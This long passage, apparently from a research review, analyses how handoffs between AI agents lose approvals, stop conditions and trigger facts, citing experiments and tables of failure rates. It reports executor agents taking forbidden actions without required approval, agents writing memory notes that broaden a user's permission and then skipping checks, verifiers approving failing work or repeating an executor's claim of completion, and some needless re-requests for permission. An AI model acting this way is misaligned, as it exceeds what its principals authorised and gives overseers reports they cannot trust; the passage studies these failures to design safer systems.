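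Compression shortens the record in one or more steps. In one example, a summary dropped the statement that a ticket's approval was not transferable, so the summary carried the approval over to a copy of the ticket.

In plan assimilation, the handoff mentions a plan or deadline before the blocker, so the requirement to stop looks like an adjustment to work already under way. In one example, a summary about a vendor had not been approved for sharing, but the handoff treated redacting it as enough preparation.

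In convergence, the record contains repeated claims that everyone agrees or that the risk is low. In one handoff, an agent treated an expired exception with a different scope as a precedent and told the next agent to escalate the matter only if it still had doubts.

In ownership deferral, an agent passes on a task with its approval still unresolved. In the published example, a note in memory looks like an authorisation, but the executor must still get approval and isn't told who can give it.

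In precedent substitution, a past approval of a similar case takes the place of the approval required for the current one. In the council example, a handoff might correctly mention that the committee approved the spring briefing in the same format, but that has no bearing on whether the committee has approved this briefing.

| Handoff | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker stated directly | 0% | 0% |
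| Compression that keeps a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan assimilation, deadline first | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Convergence, one statement of consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Plan assimilation, plan first | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence, repeated claims of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

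Repeated claims of low risk deactivated the blocker in 76.4% of handoffs, but the prerequisite was missing from the text in only 37.5%. At least 38.9% of handoffs therefore still named the unmet prerequisite, but it no longer counted as a blocker.

For multihop compression in the main experiment, a model wrote the simulated intermediate stages and the final handoff in a single call, rather than passing the task through separate agents. A smaller check did use separate agents, built with the toolkits AutoGen and LangGraph. There, multihop compression deactivated the requirement in every handoff, and executors took the forbidden action in six of eight episodes with AutoGen and seven of eight with LangGraph.

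### Why more damage did not mean more forbidden actions

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions. For every 100 deactivated handoffs, there were about 33 forbidden actions after compression and 79 after ownership deferral.

Part of the explanation may be that a shortened handoff that has lost its stop status may still recommend a safe alternative, or fallback, and an executor that follows it does no harm. The fallback was missing from 34.7% of handoffs after plan assimilation with the plan first, 38.9% after repeated claims of low risk, and 54.2% after multihop compression. Executors took the forbidden action close to 30% of the time in all three conditions. In another condition, half of the handoffs were deactivated but none lost the fallback, and executors took the forbidden action only 1.4% of the time.

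Unlike compression, ownership deferral also gives the executor apparent authorisation and the job of settling the matter itself. This would make action more likely, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The published figures pool the loss of fallbacks under ownership deferral with that under four other conditions, so ownership-deferral handoffs may simply have lost more fallbacks.

Deactivation is also a yes-or-no measure, so it can reach 100% while forbidden actions keep rising. In a separate test of compression, with 48 episodes at each level, deactivation occurred in 25% of handoffs with a light summary, and none led to forbidden actions. Deactivation was 100% for both ordinary and more compressed handoffs, but the rate of forbidden actions rose from 54.2% with the ordinary handoff to 83.3% with the more compressed one. A finer measure, the share of five indicators still present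 in the text, fell from 35.0% to 24.2%. The more compressed handoff also added language about consensus and delivery, so length alone may not have caused the increase in forbidden actions.

Models differ in how they respond to a weakened handoff. With GPT-5.4-mini, 22.7% of handoffs were deactivated, but the model never took a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning together accounted for about 219 of the 272 forbidden actions (80%) in the main experiment. In an additional test with 68 episodes per configuration, Kimi K2.5 had a deactivation rate of 63.2% but took the forbidden action in 16.2% of episodes. The average rates of forbidden action therefore depend heavily on which models are included.

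### Which repairs worked

Sun and colleagues generated new handoffs from matched tasks and restored one field at a time to find out which fields matter. Each row covers 64 episodes.

| Restored field | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 89.1% | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority | 81.2% | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 73.4% | 0% |
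| All four | 0% | 0% |

The prerequisite row is the strongest evidence that a handoff can mention a requirement without enforcing it. All of these handoffs named the missing condition, yet executors still took the forbidden action in almost three-quarters of the episodes. Telling executors what to do instead helped far more than telling them what was missing.

Another test inserted the missing statements into the damaged text. It used 64 fixed handoffs, each sent to an executor by two routes, for 128 runs per version. Restoring all four fields raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2% and reduced the rate of forbidden action from 85.2% to zero.

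The researchers then withheld one field at a time from the full repair. Leaving out the stop label reduced recognition the most. When they left out the inserted owner or the inserted fallback, recognition stayed above 91% and no executor took the forbidden action. The removals were imperfect because a withheld field could still appear in the original text. Even without the stop label, the repair still stated which action was forbidden.

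### A safe action from a damaged handoff

With the text of the same 64 handoffs unchanged, an instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting reduced the rate of forbidden action from 85.2% to 1.6%. A stricter instruction, a simulated lookup of permissions and an instruction to request human approval each reduced it to zero.

The handoffs were as bad as before, with 95.3% still deactivated. On a test that scored only the final action, the authorisation check would do almost as well as the full repair. They differ when another agent uses the same record. Suppose the agent that publishes the council's briefing checks for approval and stops. A second agent, which prepares a translation for the website from the same handoff, may not have been told to check and may publish.

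The authorisation check still has a practical advantage, because it works at the point of action and doesn't require knowing which sentence went missing. But the comparison favours it somewhat, since these executors also saw the proposed action and its safe alternative. Every task also contained a real blocker, so an executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The results therefore don't show how often such checks would hold up work the principal had approved.

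A related test did find unnecessary delay. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) 100 retail cases each, running every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but they left seven of the 300 approved ones unfinished, sometimes because they asked again for permission they already had.

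### What the rates can and cannot support

The experimenters chose transformations meant to weaken the blockers, so the 76.7% deactivation rate measures how vulnerable a handoff is to ownership deferral, not how often blockers stop binding in ordinary handoffs. The tasks are also synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions, whereas an agent in a real company could often look up the policy or ask someone.

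The executor's instructions matter as much. It was told to treat the handoff as authoritative, to use the fallback if the handoff stated an explicit blocker, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. These instructions are a reasonable way to isolate the effect of the text, and some real systems give an agent only the handoff to work from. But they partly determine the result for the stop status, because the executor had been told to obey that kind of statement. A more suspicious executor might stop at a caveat.

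The preservation score is least informative for repaired handoffs, where recognition and behaviour are better evidence. The score requires a marker, which the researchers set when they inserted all four fields but not when they inserted only some. Repaired handoffs without the inserted owner therefore scored 0%, although a fresh extraction found all four fields in 56.2% of them.

The measurement of weakening in general seems sounder. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. By majority, they marked 1.6% of the preserved group and 90.5% of the weakened group as deactivated. Their overall verdict matched the program's in 93% of cases, but agreement was only 65% on whether the handoff still named a responsible owner. That field, authority, is also the only one the experiment did not measure for ownership deferral, where it matters most. If 15% of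 the labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the increase in forbidden action would no longer be certain, but the increase in deactivation would hold even if 20% were wrong.

### Agents weaken limits without a script

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of agents changing the scope of an instruction themselves. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, an agent asked for confirmation, and the user replied with a remark such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote a note for future sessions in its own words.

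Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user does not want to be asked before actions such as deletions, and ended with "Just proceed." This resembles precedent substitution, because permission for one small action becomes permission for later ones.

In new sessions with high-stakes tasks, Sonnet 4.6 with such notes acted without a required check in 66% to 81% of episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both did so in under 1%. The rewriting was not the only cause, because the agents still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of episodes when they received the original transcript instead of a note. Here too, damage to the text was a poor guide to behaviour, since how broad a note was did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely.

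A doubt can change in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes handoffs in which one agent is uncertain between several options but has to pass on a single answer, which the next agent treats as settled. If the council's orchestrator guesses that an earlier approval covers the new briefing and writes "approved" in a status field, the next agent cannot tell that this was a guess.

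### Intact rules that still go unused

Even a rule that arrives word for word may not guide the work. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system that retrieves passages from earlier conversations and shows them to a model. In one scenario, a user mentioned in passing that every public-facing part of a program must limit the number of requests it accepts, and later asked for a new password-reset function without repeating the rule.

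The system retrieved the passage containing the rule in all 20 scenarios of this kind, but the model failed to apply the rule in 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, the model had the rule's original wording, but only as one remark among many. In a separate run, the researchers added a step that collected standing instructions from the retrieved notes and put them in a labelled block at the top. Compliance rose from 52.6% to 94.7%. With a generic summary that used the same amount of extra processing, compliance was 40.0%, so the improvement came from singling out the rules. The exact figures are uncertain with only 20 scenarios, but the difference is large.

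This failure needs a different remedy from the ones above. The rule about requests had kept all its wording, so restoring its fields would have changed nothing, and it needed a more prominent place instead.

Software can also ignore a decision that every agent recorded correctly. Deng and colleagues tested 59 publicly shared workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, in which a person approves or rejects a step. Four carried out the step after the person chose "Reject". Three never checked the answer and went on to send a customer reply, queue a video or publish a post. The fourth followed its branch for rejected items, but that branch set the status to "Approved".

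## Rules that arrive without the facts that trigger them

Some rules apply only when a condition is met, such as "If a customer matches a sanctions list, freeze the account." Suppose one agent searches the list and another can freeze accounts. If the first agent finds a match but doesn't report it, the second may leave the account open even though it has the rule word for word, and repeating the rule would not help.

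The council could also set a conditional requirement, such as an asterisk beside every provisional figure. Suppose a note in the spreadsheet marks the March figures as provisional. If the agent that reads the spreadsheet passes on the totals without the note, the writer will have the rule about asterisks but no reason to apply it.

*EAIR*, a catalogue of risks in company workflows (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), lists a fault of this kind as "incomplete evidence transfer". This is consistent with *Facts Without Rules*, where Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept facts and dropped rules, because those were facts the next agent needed for its main task. A fact that triggers a rule can look like a minor detail to an agent that does not have the rule in mind.

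### A test with bank customers

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured how often the facts that trigger a rule get lost. Their agents do compliance work at a bank, establishing who customers are and looking for signs of money laundering. An agent must escalate some cases (refer them for further review) but not others. A program generated 100 task variants from five scenarios by changing details such as countries, amounts and ownership shares. A small change, such as a holding company's stake falling from 26% to 24%, can reverse the correct action.

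Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-4.1-mini, worked on the variants in three architectures:

- Single loop: one agent handles the case from first contact to final decision.
- Chain: an intake agent, a research agent and a deciding agent work in turn, and each receives only the previous agent's summary.
- Orchestrator: one agent assigns work to subagents with limited tools and sees only their written reports.

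In all the main runs, the instructions contained the full text of the bank's policy manual, so the losses in the results below are of facts, not rules. Li and Wang also tried replacing the text with a search tool and found no systematic difference, but they tested this only with the single loop, on five tasks per model. This leaves open how a chain would perform if its agents had to look up the rules.

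### Constraint distance and fact attenuation

Constraint distance is the number of boundaries between agents that a trigger fact must cross to get from the agent that discovers it to the agent that must act on it. In a single loop, this distance is always zero. In the chain, a fact the customer tells the intake agent must cross two boundaries to reach the deciding agent. Three of the five scenarios have a distance of two: a possible sanctions match, a hidden company owner and a mistaken match with a politician.

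Fact attenuation occurs when an agent discovers a fact that is then lost in the handoffs. A program searches each handoff for predefined strings that represent the fact, and counts the fact as carried only if the strings appear in every handoff along its path. This rule comes from the paper's worked example, since its short definition is ambiguous. The table shows how many discovered facts the agents lost at distance two.

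| Model | Single loop | Chain | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

### Too little escalation and too much

Two of the scenarios mirror each other. In the first, a company has a hidden owner. The agents must identify the owner and check the name, and the result requires them to escalate. The hidden ownership is a risk signal, so if a report omits it, the company looks ordinary to the orchestrator and nobody checks the owner.

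In the second example, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public office calls for extra scrutiny, but a different date of birth and nationality. Under the bank's policy, this documented mismatch clears the customer, so the orchestrator should not escalate the case. If the report mentions the name match but not the mismatch, the orchestrator wrongly escalates it.

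The orchestrator makes the wrong decision in both cases, although the fault lies in a subagent's report. Li and Wang included both directions so that an agent could not score well by always escalating. The experiment on weakened blockers in the previous section lacked this safeguard.

The counts for Qwen2.5-32B with an orchestrator show where the facts went missing.

| Scenario | Runs | Fact discovered | Lost in a handoff | Carried to the decision |
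|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden owner | 25 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mistaken match | 25 | 16 | 14 | 2 |

For a conditional requirement, the *t* of the earlier formula has three parts. If *r* is the chance that the rule reaches the deciding agent, *d* the chance that some agent discovers the fact, and *h* the chance that the handoffs carry it, then

*t* = *r*·*d*·*h*

With the manual in the instructions, *r* is 1. For the hidden owner, *d* is 10/25 and *h* is 2/10, so *t* is 8%. Perfect handoffs alone would raise *t* to 40%, and perfect discovery alone would raise it to 20%. For the mistaken match, *t* is also 8%, and perfect handoffs would raise it to 64%.

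In the orchestrator's result for Qwen, all 26 discovered facts, including the 22 that were lost, come from these two scenarios. None come from the sanctions scenario, so the 85% loss rate doesn't measure how often a sanctions match gets lost.

### Finding more and delivering less

Li and Wang report that, with Qwen, the orchestrator found more of the relevant facts than the single loop, but fewer of those facts reached the deciding agent. They compare 27 runs in which the orchestrator found a trigger fact with 16 for the single loop, but the 27 covers every distance and the 16 only distance two. At distance two, the orchestrator's figure is 26. After the handoffs, the deciding agent had four of the orchestrator's 26 facts, seven of the chain's 16 and all 16 of the single loop's.

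Li and Wang suggest that delegation leads to more targeted questions. This may be true of Qwen, but gpt-4.1-mini shows the opposite pattern. Its orchestrator found 18 facts, compared with 27 for the single loop and 30 for the chain, and lost only one of the 18. A bank using gpt-4.1-mini would have more reason to worry about what its subagents fail to ask than about what their reports leave out.

### How much weight the counts can bear

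Qwen lost many facts in both divided architectures, and this is unlikely to be chance. The difference between the two architectures is less certain, because the 95% intervals for their loss rates overlap (about 33% to 77% for the chain and 67% to 94% for the orchestrator). These intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat variants of the same few scenarios as independent. With gpt-4.1-mini, each divided architecture lost exactly one fact, so the loss rate rose from 3% to 6% only because the agents had discovered fewer facts.

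The single loop's score is zero by definition, because an agent that hands nothing over cannot lose anything in a handoff. It can still ignore a fact in its own context. Li and Wang measure this separately as propagation loss, which counts cases where an agent discovers a fact but the required action does not follow, or a forbidden one does. Propagation loss is the fairer measure for comparing a single loop with the other designs.

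Text matching may exaggerate the losses. The strings for the mistaken match are "dob_mismatch" and "nationality_mismatch". A report that reads "the politician was born in 1951 and our customer in 1983" gives the orchestrator the date-of-birth mismatch but contains neither string. If gpt-4.1-mini copies labels from tool results more often than Qwen does, part of the gap between the models could be stylistic. Li and Wang report no human check of the matches. Reading the 22 reports counted as losses would settle much of this doubt.

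Only 8 of 596 runs (1.3%) completed the task with no critical violation and the correct decision on escalation. Even if all eight were single-loop runs, about 96% of single-loop runs would have failed. In each group of about 100 runs, 37 to 54 ended early, apparently because they reached the 25-step limit. The simulated customer was scripted to reveal facts only in response to certain words, so some agents may have missed a fact because of how they phrased a question.

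Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and Qwen ran in a compressed version. Li and Wang acknowledge that they have not shown the effect in frontier models or outside banking, and that better instructions for writing handoffs might reduce it.

### Evidence from newer models

There seems to be no direct replication with stronger models yet, but several studies test parts of the same process. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a distinctive identifier and measured how far it travelled through a team. On average it covered 80.3% of the possible distance with GPT-4.1 mini and 94.0% with Qwen-3.5-35B, a newer model of roughly the same size as the one Li and Wang used. Qwen2.5's heavy losses may therefore be a weakness of an older generation, although copying an identifier is also easier than recognising that a date of birth matters.

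In the same test, agents that combined several inputs tended to drop information that came from only one of them, a problem that teams arranged in a straight chain did not have.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested more recent systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviews of many files. Agents more often opened all the files when the instructions required subagents than when they prohibited them, which fits the finding that delegation can improve discovery. Across the main runs, agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the evidence and 1.8% when they had not.

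These figures include evidence read by subagents. Handoffs could therefore have lost at most about 17% of the defects whose evidence some agent had read, and some of that 17% must be defects that an agent read about but did not recognise. The share lost in handoffs could be higher among delegated runs alone, because the figure also covers runs without subagents.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), chains of eight agents played small games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models, including gpt-6.1-sol, learned less this way than when a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. The loss was smaller for stronger models on easy games, but larger for them on harder ones. When the writer of each note could read the full record of earlier games, notes of the same length recovered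 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest.

The agents in these games had to work out the rules over several attempts, but a bank's agent can learn a date of birth from one answer. Liu's result is closest to cases like the hidden owner, where a fact is meaningful only when combined with others.

Better models may also be hurt more by an incomplete message. In *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the benefit of dividing work as the amount of context a handoff removes, minus a penalty for the useful information it loses. The penalty is the amount of information lost multiplied by a factor that grows with the model's ability. A strong model can find what it needs in a long history, so a short summary helps it little, and a missing fact hurts its performance more. In 18 comparisons, the advantage of using several agents shrank or reversed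 when messages lost information, especially with stronger models.

Even capable models can break a rule when they lack the facts that trigger it. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) gave single agents office requests that would break company policy for reasons the agents could not see. In one, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder temporarily contains a document restricted to human resources and management. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, violated policy in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. The agents also could not see which policy applied, so the results do not isolate the effect of the missing facts.

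### What the finder needs to know

An agent can also lose a fact by reporting its conclusion instead of the evidence. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent alone can only report a 50% chance of a match, and combining their reports doesn't show whether the connectors match. In the paper's test of orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Similarly, a bank's research agent that reports "possible match, moderate risk" leaves out the dates that would resolve the question.

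Asking first can help the finder choose what to send. In another of their tests, one agent had a table and a second agent needed a single entry from it. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 questions correctly when the second agent asked for its entry, and 74 when the first agent had to send its message without knowing the question. The advantage disappeared when a compact code let the whole table fit into the message. It also depended on the second agent asking. Gemma left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than it did without the asking step.

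Agents often fail to ask each other for facts they lack. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) divided the facts needed for a decision among the agents in each group and let them discuss it. Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely considered that others might know something they did not. In Li and Wang's test, the agents that found the facts presumably had the policy manual too, so having the rules did not ensure that they reported the facts the rules depended on.

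When a fact is missing, the deciding agent has little reason to ask for it. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied a system that searches computer records for the causes of faults. In one set of 554 workers, 98 passed on nothing, and the agent that wrote the verdict could not distinguish this from a search that had found nothing.

In a separate experiment on the same system, the software cut off long tool results before the agent saw them. The agent still named the right cause in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 with complete results, because it could find the answer another way. It needed 28% to 43% more tool calls. A bank's deciding agent that can repeat the name search might recover a lost match in the same way, but only if something in the summary prompts it to look.

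## How much of the specification the producer needs

A producer that lacks part of the specification can sometimes still meet it, because the missing detail may be in the files it works on or a reviewer may notice the gap. To measure the effect of an incomplete brief, researchers have to withhold the specification from the producer and score the finished output. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) did this, mostly with programming and data tasks.

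### An agent that edits but cannot read the requirements

TeamBench divides each task among a Planner, an Executor and a Verifier, which correspond to an orchestrator, a producer and a reviewer. Each works in a separate container, an isolated environment with only the files and tools for its role.

| Role | Reads the full requirements | Edits files and runs commands | Gives the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
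| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Executor | No | Yes | No |
| Verifier | Yes | No | Yes |

The Executor starts with the benchmark's short summary of the task and has to learn the rest from the Planner's messages. The Verifier can read the Executor's files and test logs but cannot run tests. It can send feedback to the Executor, and it records its verdict in a sign-off file.

Of the 851 task templates, 650 come from bug reports in open-source software. Another 161 have critical constraints that appear only in the full requirements. In one task, a program combines three programming languages whose tools expect different file layouts. Only the full requirements specify the right layout. An agent without the full requirements picked the wrong layout and scored 0.10 out of 1. A single agent with them spent most of its steps on the wrong part of the program and scored 0.45, while the team scored 1.00.

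Kim and colleagues ran the same tasks in five set-ups:

- Informed single agent: one agent with the full requirements and all the tools.
- Uninformed single agent: the same agent without the full requirements.
- Full team: Planner, Executor and Verifier.
- No Planner: the Executor works from the short summary, and the Verifier has the full requirements.
- No Verifier: the Planner instructs the Executor, and nobody reviews the work.

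A fixed program grades each result. The partial score is the share of checks the result meets, and a pass requires meeting all of them.

### Pass rates with and without the requirements

The main comparison covers 90 tasks and 13 models. Four small open models failed mostly because of malformed tool calls and overfull context windows. The other nine had these pass rates:

| Model | Informed single agent | Uninformed single agent | Full team | No Verifier | No Planner |
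|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 23.3% | 28.9% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% | 1.1% | 18.9% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 27.8% | 22.2% | 28.9% | 25.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8% | 25.6% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
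| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash Lite | 5.6% | 21.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 8.9% |
| Mean of the nine | 19.5% | 26.5% | 27.3% | 21.2% | 19.8% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that teams helped models that scored low as informed single agents, and suggest that those models had too little planning context on their own. The second column makes this explanation hard to accept. Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% of the tasks with the requirements and 27.8% without them, although the uninformed agent had no plan either. Five of the nine models did better uninformed. Knowing the requirements is unlikely to have made them worse programmers, so something else in the set-ups probably affected the pass rates. Haiku 4.5's drop from 28.9% to 1.1% when the team lost only its Verifier also suggests a technical cause.

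The strongest model, Opus 4.7, does not show this anomaly. It passed 30 of the 90 tasks when uninformed, 32 when informed and 34 as a team, so withholding the requirements made little difference.

Kim and colleagues also compared the five set-ups on 155 tasks with one model, Gemini-3 Flash, using partial scores. The full team scored 0.5 percentage points higher than the informed single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the Planner raised the score by 2.4 points, with most of the gain on hard tasks whose requirements contained decision rules that the Executor couldn't infer.

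The team scored 15.7 points higher than the informed single agent on the 20% of tasks where that agent scored lowest, but about 7 to 10 points lower on the 60% where it scored highest. Part of this pattern would appear even if the team were no better on hard tasks, because results vary between runs. The lowest group includes tasks on which the single agent was unlucky, and any second attempt would tend to score higher there.

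In an analysis of 792 runs on 15 tasks, the Planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the Executor's commands and their results. The 24% figure understates what the Executor took in, because an agent can obey a ban without typing the forbidden term. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that much of the loss may happen after the requirements reach the producer.

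### A reanalysis of the published runs

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) later reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks. After matching, 164 model-task pairs had results in all five set-ups. On these pairs, the full team's pass rate was 13.4 percentage points higher than the uninformed single agent's.

The team's apparent lead over the informed single agent was even larger, 35.4% against 15.9%, but most of it arose because single agents often didn't write the sign-off file, which the default grader requires for a pass. When Heng counted runs that failed only on the sign-off as passes, the team passed 36.0% and the informed single agent 31.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

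By subtraction, the uninformed single agent's pass rate was about 22%. Giving one agent the full requirements therefore seems to achieve much of what the team achieved. But the team also used more computation, so Heng treats the comparison as descriptive, not causal. In the nine-model averages above, the team led the uninformed agent by only 0.8 points. The harm from leaving the producer uninformed thus seems to depend heavily on the tasks and models in the sample.

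The two analyses also disagree about the Verifier. Removing it lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points in Heng's sample but raised the partial score by 5.5 points in the test with Gemini-3 Flash. A few models may account for this difference. In the table above, removing the Verifier lowered the average pass rate by about 6 points, but by less than one point when Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 are excluded.

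### Can a reviewer make up for what the producer was not told?

The set-up without a Planner pairs an uninformed Executor with a fully informed Verifier, which tests whether a reviewer with the full specification can catch omissions and send the work back. On hard tasks, the pair scored no better than the uninformed Executor alone (a difference of −0.006 over 202 comparisons). In the table above, the pair passed fewer tasks with seven of the nine models.

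Verifiers approved too much failing work. Kim and colleagues compared 1,083 verdicts with the grader's results, in teams that mixed models from three companies.

| Verifier | Submissions that failed the grader | Share of failing work approved | Share of approved work that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 432 of 553 (78%) | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 233 of 331 (70%) | 60% | 59% |
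| Gemini-3 Flash | 113 of 199 (57%) | 77% | 55% |
| All | 778 of 1,083 (72%) | 49% | 57% |

Approval from Gemini-3 Flash was almost no evidence that a submission was correct, since 57% of the submissions it received failed the grader and 55% of those it approved also failed. Across all three models, Verifiers rejected only 6.6% of correct work. Some Verifiers approved work without looking at the Executor's evidence, and others repeated the Executor's claim that it had finished.

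Another 942 runs produced no verdict. Counting these as rejections of failing work lowers the false-approval rate from 49.4% to 22.3%. The grader may be wrong in some cases, because an audit found evidence of a passing solution for only 58 of the 90 main tasks. On the tasks that passed the full audit, Verifiers still approved 38.7% of failing work.

The earlier formula can include the reviewer. Let *b* again be the chance that a producer meets a requirement it was not told about, and let *v* be the chance that the reviewer catches a violation and gets it corrected. The requirement is then met with probability

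*b* + (1 − *b*)·*v*

With *b* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.506, the share of failing work that the Verifiers rejected, the result is about 0.60, compared with 0.95 for the producer that had the requirement in the earlier example. This *v* is probably too high, because a Verifier can reject work for the wrong reason and the correction can fail. A reviewer that can run tests might do better than these Verifiers.

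Review can also damage work that was nearly right. In a repair to the web framework Django, the Verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the Executor broke an existing test while adding it.

People in the reviewing role were lenient too. In all 11 sessions with three-person teams, the human reviewer approved the work, which met 60% of the checks on average. Participants named missing information as a main cause of trouble in 14 of 32 questionnaires, and named missed verification in only four.

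A reviewer that lacks the requirement cannot supply it. In one of Heng's experiments, an agent had to name the current version from a log of changes, but the last change was hidden, which left three equally likely answers. A planner and a verifier together got 13 of 40 right, about the same as guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the current version raised the score to 40 of 40.

Reviewers can still find faults that do not depend on the principal's particular wishes. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a review agent that finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that this agent works best when it starts without the coding agent's context, partly because it then questions choices the coding agent took for granted. The coding agent, which knows the user's instructions, decides which findings to act on. A reviewer like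 this can catch a security flaw, but it would have no reason to object to a 900-word briefing if nobody had told it the word limit.

### The case for sharing the full context

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that each agent should see everything the others have seen and done. In Yan's example, an orchestrator divides the task of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent misreads its part and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original.

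Yan considers it insufficient to copy the original request into both briefs, because a real request often develops over a long conversation and the orchestrator may have looked things up before dividing the work. Any of those details can change what a subtask means. Yan therefore advises developers to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages".

Even that does not help agents that work at the same time, because each makes decisions the others cannot see, such as the choice of a visual style. In 2025, Yan's default was a single agent working in sequence. For very long tasks, Yan would have another model compress the history, but calls this hard to get right. The earlier findings on summaries support this, since they showed that compression can drop the rules while keeping the facts.

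By 2026, Yan had narrowed this position to say that only one agent should write, though others may search, review and advise. Yan still recommends sharing as much context as possible, except with the code reviewer. Cognition's agents that manage other agents gave overly detailed instructions by default, even when they had little context on the code. They also acted as if their subagents had the same information they did, which plausibly causes incomplete briefs.

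### The case for a scoped brief

Anthropic's account of its research system supports the opposite default, the four-part brief described earlier (objective, output format, tools and boundaries). The company argues that separate contexts let subagents investigate independently, so one agent's early choices do not steer all the others. In one example, the system found the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing the search among subagents, while a single agent failed.

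Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, adds that irrelevant material can make an agent's answers worse. A customer-support agent might retrieve more than 2,000 tokens of order history while diagnosing a technical fault. If a subagent looks up the order instead, the support agent needs only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Anthropic recommends using subagents for well-defined subtasks that produce a lot of material, most of it irrelevant to the main task.

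Anthropic advises against giving the planning, programming and testing of the same feature to different agents, because each handoff loses context. In one of its experiments with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. TeamBench divides tasks in a similar way, so Anthropic would probably not expect TeamBench's teams to do especially well.

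The two companies therefore agree more than their articles' titles suggest. Both accept short briefs for searches and want one agent to do closely connected work. They differ mainly about producers that have to work separately. Anthropic relies on a clear brief and a precise interface between the parts, while Yan wants producers to have the history as well.

Both positions rest mainly on experience with the companies' own products. The closest controlled test is another part of TeamBench, with 25 tasks and models from three companies. Teams whose agents shared their tools and message history passed 42.7% of runs, and teams whose agents had separate tools and histories passed 40.5%. In a third version, agents shared only the conversation. These teams passed 48.0% of their completed runs, but 48 of the 150 planned runs were missing, and counting these as failures lowers the figure to 32.7%.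 The results don't clearly favor either position.

Much of the disagreement is about the history of the work. The specification is usually far shorter than that history, so a developer can give every producer all the requirements without copying the conversation.

### Do more requirements mean less compliance?

Sending the whole specification could still backfire if each added requirement makes the others harder to follow. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* using IFScale, a benchmark in which models write a business report that must include up to 500 specified words. When given all 500 words, the best of the 20 models included 68% of them.

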